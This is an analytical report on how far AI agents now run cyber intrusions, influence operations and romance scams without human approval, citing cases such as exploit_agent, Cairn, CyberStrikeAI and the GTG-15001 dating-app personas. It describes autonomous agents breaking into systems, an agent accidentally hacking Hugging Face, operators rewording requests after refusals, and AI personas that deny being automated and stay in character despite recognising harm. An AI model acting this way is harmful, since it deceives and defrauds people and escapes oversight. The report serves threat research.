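GTG-20006's intrusion at a North African government technology authority illustrates how much damage an attacker can do when people remain closely involved. The group took over the organisation's central account server and stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. The ShinyHunters cases allow a closer comparison. The affiliate whose agents did nearly all the work took data from about 200 customers of one software supplier. In another breach of a software supplier, the attacker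 took data from thousands of customers, using Claude more as an assistant to make sense of the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk.

The Cairn hacker's campaign, by contrast, involved very little human direction and apparently did little harm to some victims. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that the agents had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Companies have an interest in playing down a breach, and Claims Journal notes that Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Even so, the number of companies breached is a poor measure of how serious the campaign was.

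Autonomy can still increase the total harm, because it changes which victims are worth attacking. Anthropic argues that autonomy cuts the attacker's costs but leaves the possible gains much the same, so targets that used to be too poor or too obscure become profitable. Fagerland estimated that the Cairn campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. At an invented wage of $20 an hour, a person doing the same 23 hours of work would have cost $460 per success, before counting the failures. At those costs, attacking a victim worth $200 to a criminal would lose money if a person did the work but make money if the agents did.

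By the same arithmetic, human approval will probably last longest in attacks on a few valuable victims. GTG-50020 wanted at least $1.5 million for the data it had stolen from one victim, and a ten-minute review there would have cost about $3 at $20 an hour. At the same rate, reviewing each of the 1,200 sites for ten minutes would have added $4,000 to the Cairn hacker's $5,000 bill, so attackers who go after thousands of small victims have a strong reason not to keep a person in charge.

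## Intrusions in which no one approved the steps

The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes an attack framework that the analysts named exploit_agent. It found flaws, wrote attacks and launched them without anyone approving the launch. Attackers had therefore automated the move from finding a flaw to breaking in, the step at which GTG-1002's operators had stopped their agents.

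This is the first case that Google has identified, which is a safer description than Google's claim that it was a first. GTG-50020 was already letting agents break in without approval by August.

### How exploit_agent worked

A security fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it corrects, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that the exploit_agent system watched widely used software for new fixes, inferred the flaw behind each one, drafted an attack and launched it. The system ran on leading commercial models and models hosted on the attackers' own machines. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) adds that once the system had identified a flaw, it could attack without approval or further instructions.

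Exploit_agent "discovered" flaws only in a limited sense, because the software's developers had already found and fixed them. CyberInsider reported that, as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers automate the whole path from discovery to attack for zero-days, which are flaws the developer doesn't know about. Exploit_agent doesn't change that. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on flaws with a published fix, because there is a limited amount of code to examine.

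### Whether it succeeded

Google found the framework on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen files. The server held data taken from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted web shells left by rival attackers.

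Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attackers had used AI models to find the flaws, write the attack code and gain unauthorised access to organisations. Her statement is the most direct evidence that the automated part worked. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

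The stolen data shows that somebody broke into those organisations, but it doesn't prove that exploit_agent took all of it, because the operator could have taken some by running the other scripts by hand. To tie a particular theft to exploit_agent, an investigator would need logs that link the automated attack to the stolen files.

It is also unclear how much of each intrusion ran unattended. Otto writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Exploring the network and copying data come later, and a person may well have done both.

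Some of the AI-written attacks that Google saw did not work. Otto gives an example that isn't specific to exploit_agent. Within days of the 21 October release of fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, most of them useless and probably written by AI. This kind of error matters less to an operator who attacks many websites than invented passwords did to GTG-1002's operators. If a framework can launch a doubtful attack with almost no effort or expense, the operator can test the code by launching it, and nobody needs to check it first. However, this produces many failed attempts, which defenders might notice.

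### What people decided outside the automated part

Somebody had to build exploit_agent and set it up. The best evidence is a Russian comment in its configuration file that tells the user to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in the chat. (An API key is a code that connects software to an account with an AI provider.) Whoever followed that instruction probably knew that the system would attack by itself, and so approved all the later break-ins in advance, though this is inferred from one label in one file.

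The comment suggests that a Russian speaker wrote or used the framework, but not necessarily both. Google did not name a group or a state.

The operator also had to supply access to AI. The request for keys shows that the framework was meant to use outside providers, but not whether the operator paid for the accounts. The access may have been stolen, since Matthews reports that Google also found criminals reselling access to paid AI services. A provider that spotted the activity could cancel a key, but the models on the attackers' own machines would keep running. The published details of the case don't show whether those models could write working attacks on their own.

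Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every vulnerable site it could find would probably have targeted more countries, so a person may have restricted it to France or given it a list of sites. The pattern could also have come from the choice of software to monitor, if French publishers and schools happened to use that software heavily. Neither explanation requires anyone to have picked the victims individually.

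We know least about what the operator wanted. The web shells would have let someone return to a hacked site, and deleting rivals' shells would have kept other criminals out. Both fit an operator who planned to sell access or use it later, but no reported sale, ransom demand or leak confirms this. We can be fairly confident that a person intended to use the access somehow, but only because people rarely build and run such a system for no reason.

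### A campaign built and launched in under six hours

Humans did most of the building of the framework for GTG-1002. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which AI also did much of the building.

According to CyberInsider, the attacker wanted money and had compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign to collect other organisations' passwords and keys. The agents managed the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses as they worked, and they collected thousands of credentials.

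CyberInsider writes that the agents did this without "continuous human input". That rules out a person directing every action, but someone could still have approved a few of them. Six hours is also short enough for one person to have stayed at the keyboard throughout. So this campaign, unlike exploit_agent, isn't clear evidence that no one approved the steps.

It is better evidence that people had less to do beforehand. Even so, the six hours may understate the human work, because the agents followed standing instructions that existed before the campaign began. Someone had written or obtained those files, which could have taken much longer.

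Google found more evidence of automation on a different server, where attackers ran a platform called Recon. It could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. A person testing one secret a minute would need almost 400 hours to check them all. Attackers working at that scale have to automate the checking, whether or not they require a person to approve the steps.

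Google also saw a China-linked espionage group try to design an agent that could study a target and choose what to do next, but the group got no further than trying to build the framework.

### Ready-made attack frameworks

Attackers can also download a framework instead of building one. Several of the most popular were made for penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, but they work just as well without consent. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned in October that attackers were using ARTEX and other such frameworks for "highly-automated intrusions". In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard hacking tools to attack several kinds of system.

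A framework's capabilities are poor evidence of how a particular attacker used it. One attacker ran a customised version of PentAGI between late August and early October 2026 to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses. GTG-1002's operators gave their first approval only after scanning, so the PentAGI case doesn't show whether anyone would have approved a break-in. Another attacker used Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Riley describes attackers using these frameworks for discrete steps of live intrusions, which is consistent with a person starting each step or leaving the framework to run unattended, as the hacker who used Cairn against shopping sites did.

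TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings.

On the first server, an attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents. The framework covered everything from reconnaissance to exfiltration and report writing. In a short period in October 2026, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI concluded that the reports came from a structured process that the platform ran, not from an operator's own notes. The reports are good evidence that the platform did the work, but they could have looked the same if an operator had clicked "approve" between stages.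 Testing an organisation for weaknesses is also not the same as breaching it, and the summary doesn't include the number of organisations the attacker got into.

A person led the attacks from the second server over 24 days in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and tool development. In one attack, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, Windows credentials and email. The operator of the third server had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI described this operator as experienced, with established habits for automating work and managing evidence.

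All three attackers were active in 2026 and could have downloaded the same free software, but only one handed over the whole workflow. An experienced operator with scripts that already work may see little to gain from switching. Some attackers may therefore keep approving steps even after the tools make approval optional.

The number of agents doesn't show whether a person approved their work either. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. At GTG-1002's pace of review, one person might well have kept up with a dozen agents.

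### The five Swiss cases

In late November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents. Its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of the five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five were aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that the agency had said two days earlier that the agents got in every time, and that it did not explain the change.

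Four out of five is not a reliable estimate of the success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily within a few days of one another, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

It is also unknown whether a person approved any step in these cases. The agency attributed them to agentic offensive frameworks, which it describes as agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own. That is a description of a type of tool, and the agency has not published a record of who did what in each attack. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so researchers have no known operator to question or server to search. The agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of such frameworks, so what TrendAI learned about CyberStrikeAI in Japan can't show whether a person approved steps in these attacks.

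Italy's national incident response team made a stronger claim in the same week. In cases it had observed itself, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, and it described such agents as running in parallel without human input. At that speed, it is unlikely that an operator approved each step, but the team was probably watching from the victims' side, where approvals would be hard to see.

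### Three meanings of "fully automated"

People use "fully automated" for at least three different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

In the weakest sense of "automated", nobody approves anything during the intrusion. Exploit_agent fits this definition, at least from the release of a fix to the break-in, and so does the Cairn hacker's campaign. The six-hour campaign, the Japanese case and the Swiss attacks may also fit, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. Defenders can't stop this kind of attack by interfering with approvals, because there are none. They may still be able to target the keys, the server or the person who set up the attack.

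A second meaning is that nobody chooses the individual victims. Either can be true without the other. GTG-50020's operator wrote a file for each target and then let the agents attack without asking for approval, while another operator could let software find the victims and still approve each break-in. The best new example is an August campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print management software. According to Information Age, the attackers used language models to compile the target lists and then attacked hundreds of organisations. A person presumably still chose to target PaperCut's customers. In exploit_agent's case, the French victims could have come from a hand-picked list, a general rule or no rule at all.

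The strongest meaning is that no human purpose lies behind the attack. The title of TechRadar's August 2026 opinion piece, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, comes close to this. But the piece claims that an autonomous agent carried out an intrusion into an AI platform "start to finish", which an agent can do on somebody's orders. The title would be wrong about exploit_agent, because whoever built it and supplied the keys could in principle be arrested.

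As far as anyone can tell, all of the criminal campaigns here had a human purpose. The closest case to an attack without one is an accident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto writes that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. OpenAI had still built the agent and was running it for some reason, but it seems that no one wanted the break-in.

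## Human direction in AI-assisted influence operations

In most of the influence operations that AI companies exposed in 2026, people made more of the decisions themselves than the hackers behind exploit_agent did, even when AI wrote nearly all the text. Anthropic described nine such operations in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four more. Each began with someone who wanted to sway an audience, and then a person or software had to choose the message, approve the text, run the accounts and get the material to real readers.

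### Who sets the aim and the message

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran GTG-54002. It built about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The sites took different political sides, and the agency sometimes used Claude to rewrite one story with opposite slants for different audiences. Clients apparently chose the side and the agency supplied the articles, but this is inferred from the output because Anthropic could not identify the clients.

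The operator of GTG-04001, the propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, seems to have had an employer. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023. The operator told Claude to work the pro-Russian, anti-French message into each story. In Kenya, the person behind GTG-54004 gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, and used the same template to advertise shops.

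The influence operation GTG-54006 had no known client. One person in northern Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that prompted Claude for fabricated news in fixed batches. The stories praised the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them.

In none of these cases did AI choose whom to support, though defenders rarely get to see people making that choice.

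### Who approves the text

The four accounts in GTG-24015 belonged to people producing news for Russian state media, who used Claude roughly as a sub-editor. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned local news and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. Another belonged to a contractor who wrote in Spanish under a presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo. A third user worked for a state-owned outlet and used Claude to write captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live television.

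People directing influence operations sometimes used their editorial control to hide uncertainty. In one Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and a person told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. By contrast, GTG-1002's operators checked Claude's work because it invented passwords.

The operator in GTG-04001 also used Claude to supervise staff at the radio station. Claude wrote a scoring system for articles, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire.

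OpenAI found a chain of command in an operation it calls "No Bell", which published articles about African politics that praised Russia. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in instructions, written in Russian, from someone they described as their manager. These included edits and detailed feedback on particular articles.

GTG-84006 combined a formal hierarchy with an unusually independent AI agent. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media. They shared an agent whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. A committee approved output, and content correctors and then managers formally reviewed it.

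The same agent impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. Anthropic doesn't specify which material the committee saw, but articles and videos seem much more likely than chat replies, because a committee could hardly have approved every message in a live conversation. If so, the group required approval for what it published and gave the agent more freedom in private, where a mistake could have exposed the impersonation but would have embarrassed the movement less.

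The Bangladeshi operation had the least review. Each batch contained 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or at least 100 batches. Other software turned the text into videos, and a separate script scheduled them on YouTube a month or more ahead. That left time for someone to read the stories before they were published, but nothing in the process required it, and Anthropic described human oversight as minimal.

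The operator also had little reason to check for made-up facts, since they do no harm to a story that is supposed to be false, whereas a made-up password stops an intrusion. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Human approval may therefore last longer where an employer or client cares about the exact message than where the operator only wants a large supply of stories. Reading GTG-54002's 8,913 articles at two minutes each would have taken about 300 hours. An agency might spend that much time for an important client, but probably not on filler.

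### Who runs the accounts

Running fake accounts is repetitive work, and operators have automated much of it. GTG-84005, a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, managed about a thousand accounts on X. Its software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and renewed the account's cookies and internet address. A person could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

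Other operations still used staff. In "Trolling Stone", people in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. A for-hire operator in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and to send daily progress updates. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company for provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to polish work reports on building believable accounts and keeping backups, and asked it for code to automate logins and interactions.

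The largest workforce appears in status reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports referred to 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. OpenAI matched some of the activity to real posts but couldn't verify the staffing figures, which officials may have exaggerated to their superiors.

### How far the operations spread

Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the social media analysis company Graphika, published *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 to compare how far influence operations spread. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either several communities on one platform or one community on several platforms, and a Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the material. In Category Five, celebrities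 or politicians amplify it, and in Category Six it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

| Operation | Main routes to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-24015 | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None published |
| GTG-04001 | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| GTG-84006 | The movement's own television, radio and social media, plus private chats | Two |
| GTG-54002 | About 70 fake sites and several hundred X accounts | Two |
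| GTG-54006 | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| No Bell | Fake Facebook news pages and articles on African news sites | Low Four |
| Trolling Stone | Fake Facebook news pages and articles on Argentinian news sites | Low Four |
| Chinese contractor's team | Fake X accounts | One |

The ratings are only loosely related to audience size. "Trolling Stone" typically got fewer than ten reactions to a Facebook post, but it reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. A daily radio broadcast also got a Category Four rating. Anthropic put GTG-54006 in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels, though it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

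The Breakout Scale also does not measure persuasion. Analysts can use it without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that behaviour change is the only rigorous measure, and that researchers should compare behaviour after an operation with what would probably have happened without it. None of the case reports makes this comparison.

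*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for fitting operations meant to go viral better than those that aren't. For example, Category Two reflects very little of the harm GTG-84006 could cause to the people it profiled. Posing as an activist, the group sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts, a tiny audience. But it also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, who could be in danger if the wrong person obtained the profiles.

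Though the evidence is limited, most of the material seems to have attracted very little attention. Anthropic saw little or no genuine engagement with most of the content it found. In one of the Chinese status reports, a unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The unit had no obvious reason to understate its success.

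The numbers are low partly because they come from AI companies, which often catch an operation while people are still building it. Anthropic stopped several before they could gain an audience.

Anthropic also concluded that the widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters on radio and television. This is plausible because these outlets already had listeners and viewers before anyone used Claude. But Anthropic published no audience figures for the broadcasts. The only count it gave for GTG-24015 was about 2,000 views of a Telegram post, and it couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output had involved Claude. Owning a broadcaster doesn't guarantee a high rating, since GTG-84006 had access to television and satellite radio and stayed in Category Two.

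The best evidence that distribution matters more than writing comes from "Fish Food", a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers.

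One tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as another, but its account had about 725 times as many followers. Per follower, it got less than four times as many views. The wording, the timing or X's recommendations could explain the remaining difference. Six tweets are a small sample, but the comparison is close to controlled because the same model wrote all of them from the same prompt.

### Whether distribution is the chokepoint

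A model's refusal to write the text does not reliably stop an operation. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese law enforcement user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. By the end of the month, the user had asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also described experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. When Claude refused requests from GTG-84005's operator, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

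Every influence operation aimed at a public audience has to distribute its material, and defenders can usually see the result, so distribution largely meets the first two tests of a chokepoint. How often a block works, and for how long, depends on the distribution route.

New fake accounts are easy to remove and to replace, so removing them keeps an operation small without necessarily ending it. According to the Chinese user, platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. OpenAI still found new accounts posting the same memes in November, but they had hardly any readers. GTG-54002 created most of its 250 or more commenting accounts in two months.

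An account with 600,000 followers is much harder to replace, because its owner may have needed years to attract them. Operators can sometimes buy an existing account or page instead. A Facebook page in "No Bell" called "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from somebody else. But a large audience interested in the right subject is harder to buy than a page, and platforms can look for sudden changes of name or topic.

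The clearest human decision point is at independent news sites, where someone outside the operation usually has to accept the article. "No Bell" placed many of its pieces under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. An editor could have made the same check in a few minutes, yet 53 articles appeared online under his name. If an editor had rejected an article, the operators could still have tried another site.

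Some influence operations also depend on people who appear in person. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank whose Russian operators used ChatGPT only for social media posts and other promotional material. Online traces suggested that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. A conference organiser who checked the institute's publications could have discovered the copying, since 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copies.

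State broadcasters are the hardest route to block because the editor who could reject the story works for the same side as its author, and no platform can take an FM station off the air. Wagner created and funded the station in GTG-04001. To get its material onto the Central African Republic's national broadcaster too, the operators gave places on a Russian training course for journalists in return for airtime. Managers at the national broadcaster could have declined the deal, but the country's government had good relations with Russia. Governments abroad can sanction the sponsors, which may deter some of them but won't take the station off the air.

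Blocking distribution is useful mainly against operations that need someone else's audience. It is much less effective against a state that uses its own broadcast outlets, which probably reach the largest audiences.

### Whether AI agents could build their own audiences

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that operators may soon need neither staff nor other people's audiences. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt to people's responses in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms.

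In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. They argue that AI agents could map a social network, find a receptive community, join it with convincing profiles and slang, and win followers over months. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Readers might then mistake thousands of coordinated accounts for people who had reached the same view independently.

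If a shortage of labour held earlier operations back, AI could help an operation grow its own large accounts, and defenders would gain less from protecting existing ones. But more posts and faster testing may not help much if people ignored those operations because they had no reason to trust or follow the accounts.

Experiments show that agents can coordinate without staff. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial social network with 10 influence agents and 40 simulated ordinary users. The researchers told the influence agents to promote a candidate and a hashtag but gave them no tactics. In one version the agents knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they periodically voted on strategy.

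The ordinary users were also AI agents. Their re-shares rose from 0.75 per post in the first version to 1.02 when the operation's agents knew their teammates and 1.19 when they voted. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience did not become more diverse. The operation's agents also directed most of their own re-shares at one another, up to 96% once they knew their teammates. They learned to act as a team but got only modestly more attention from outsiders.

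*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated operation, in which an AI "manager" assessed progress and sent guidance to AI operators, much as the human manager in "No Bell" gave feedback. In the main tests, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account. A larger run had 100,000 simulated civilians.

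After subtracting the changes in matched runs without operators, the researchers found that trust in Russia rose by 0.13 on a ten-point scale, as did support for eating insects. In a separate test, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. But the researchers had written the rule that turned reading into belief:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the person's weight × repetition weight × rate of change × direction × the judge's confidence

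The rule for updating simulated civilians' opinions combined an AI judge's scores for each post's persuasiveness and direction, the judge's reported confidence, and other terms that the researchers configured. This rule made civilians change their minds when they saw relevant posts from trusted sources. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion, but the experiment does show that software can run a campaign from planning to evaluation once people have set the goal.

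In another simulation, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for messages from many sources over the same amount of exposure from fewer sources. This simulation also tested AI agents, and people may respond differently to apparent agreement.

Two experiments with real people give better evidence of whether an AI account can win attention. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants who had access to an AI bot chose to follow it at least once. Of those, 54.4% followed it for all three rounds, which is about 38% of everyone with access. However, the bot promoted accurate beliefs in a small network the researchers had set up, so it didn't have to find an audience or avoid removal.

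In the other experiment, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts on a real platform, the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", or about 8 per 100 comments. Users award a delta when a comment changes their view.

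The Reddit experiment is decent evidence that AI can persuade strangers who have asked to hear counterarguments. It is much weaker evidence for a swarm, because the forum supplied the audience and people approved the text. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment for harm. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the university told the news site it would not publish the results.

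*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder also led the 2025 swarm paper, with different co-authors. The 2026 team expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with local people supplying judgement, credibility and access to accounts. This seems especially likely in African languages that models handle poorly, although the same weakness makes automated moderation less effective.

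One framework describes four levels of AI use in influence operations. At the first, people use AI to produce content, and at the second, they also use it to maintain many distinct personas that they still direct. At the third, agents adapt their messages and targets to the audience's response with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. GTG-24015 and GTG-04001 fit the first level, and GTG-54002 is close to the second. GTG-54006 needed less supervision than those three, but its scripts followed a fixed routine, so it was no closer to being a swarm of adaptive agents. GTG-84006 came nearest to the third level because its agent had a lasting memory and answered real people as they replied. Its operators still updated the memory files themselves when they wanted the agent to behave differently.

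## Where fraud schemes still need real people

AI can now do most of the writing in a relationship or investment fraud. Criminals still use people to appear on camera, press victims for the largest payments and, in many scam compounds, type the messages.

OpenAI divides a scam into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (messages that stir up emotion) and a "sting" (getting the money). Many relationship scams have one more step before the sting, when the victim wants proof that the other person exists.

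### Finding victims

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", a scam that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to Telegram. The scammers chose the audience, but none of them had to talk to a target before he reached Telegram.

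Other operations put one worker in charge of a very large number of first contacts. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each victim fall in love. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month with software built on American AI models. He recalled chatting with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. The monthly total is roughly 1,700 people a day, which leaves about half a minute for each even in a 16-hour shift, so most of them probably got little more than an opening message.

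### Building trust

The best evidence on this stage is the romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 5 victims and the 145 insiders. From late 2024 they asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all said that workers used ChatGPT every day. A worker would paste in a victim's messages, ask for a reply, a translation or a more polished draft, and copy the result back into the chat. Fewer than 35% described anything more automated, such as a trial in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI agent handling the whole trust-building stage.

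The researchers based their figure of 87% for scripted chat work in the Myanmar division on floor plans that trafficked workers sketched and staffing data that HR staff confirmed. The figure comes from one workplace, so it may not hold for other compounds.

Their week-long experiment tested whether AI could do that work. Of 36 volunteers, 4 took part only in a pilot and 10 withdrew. The remaining 22 rated the AI partner higher than the human one on overall trust (p = 0.007, meaning that if there were no real difference, about 7 in 1,000 such experiments would show a gap at least this large) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One volunteer asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

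The difference in obedience is less certain. Only about 10 people (46%) installed an app that the AI recommended, and about 4 (18%) installed one that the human recommended. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, and they gave different reasons for installing them, so some of the gap may have come from the apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's text.

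The researchers also banned voice notes, calls and video. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can win trust through written messages, but it doesn't show what happens when the other person asks for a video call.

Asking a chat partner in writing whether they were an AI gave no protection in tests by Gressel and colleagues. They gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each model five such questions, repeating each question 20 times. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 sessions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

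Automatic filters did no better, because the conversations look friendly. The researchers ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues. No tool flagged more than 18.8% of them, and every flag the researchers inspected was for something innocent. In the same test, Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the tax-scam dialogues, in which the scammer made open threats.

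### Proving that the persona is real

By April 2026, one company had automated the chatting almost completely but still hired people for this step. The company, a China-based app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

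Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that fortnight, or roughly 36 per persona per day. The studio would have needed about 117 people to match that, each sending one message every 30 seconds for 12 hours every day.

The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and had instructions never to admit they were automated. They changed the subject if a user asked for a photo or a video call. Other software faked likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, but stayed in character in its replies.

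The studio recruited gig workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed as the AI personas, with about one real person for every three personas. If that ratio held across the network, there were about 1,600 real profiles, though Anthropic has not published a headcount. The workers' main role was to reassure users that the app was genuine. They took live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do.

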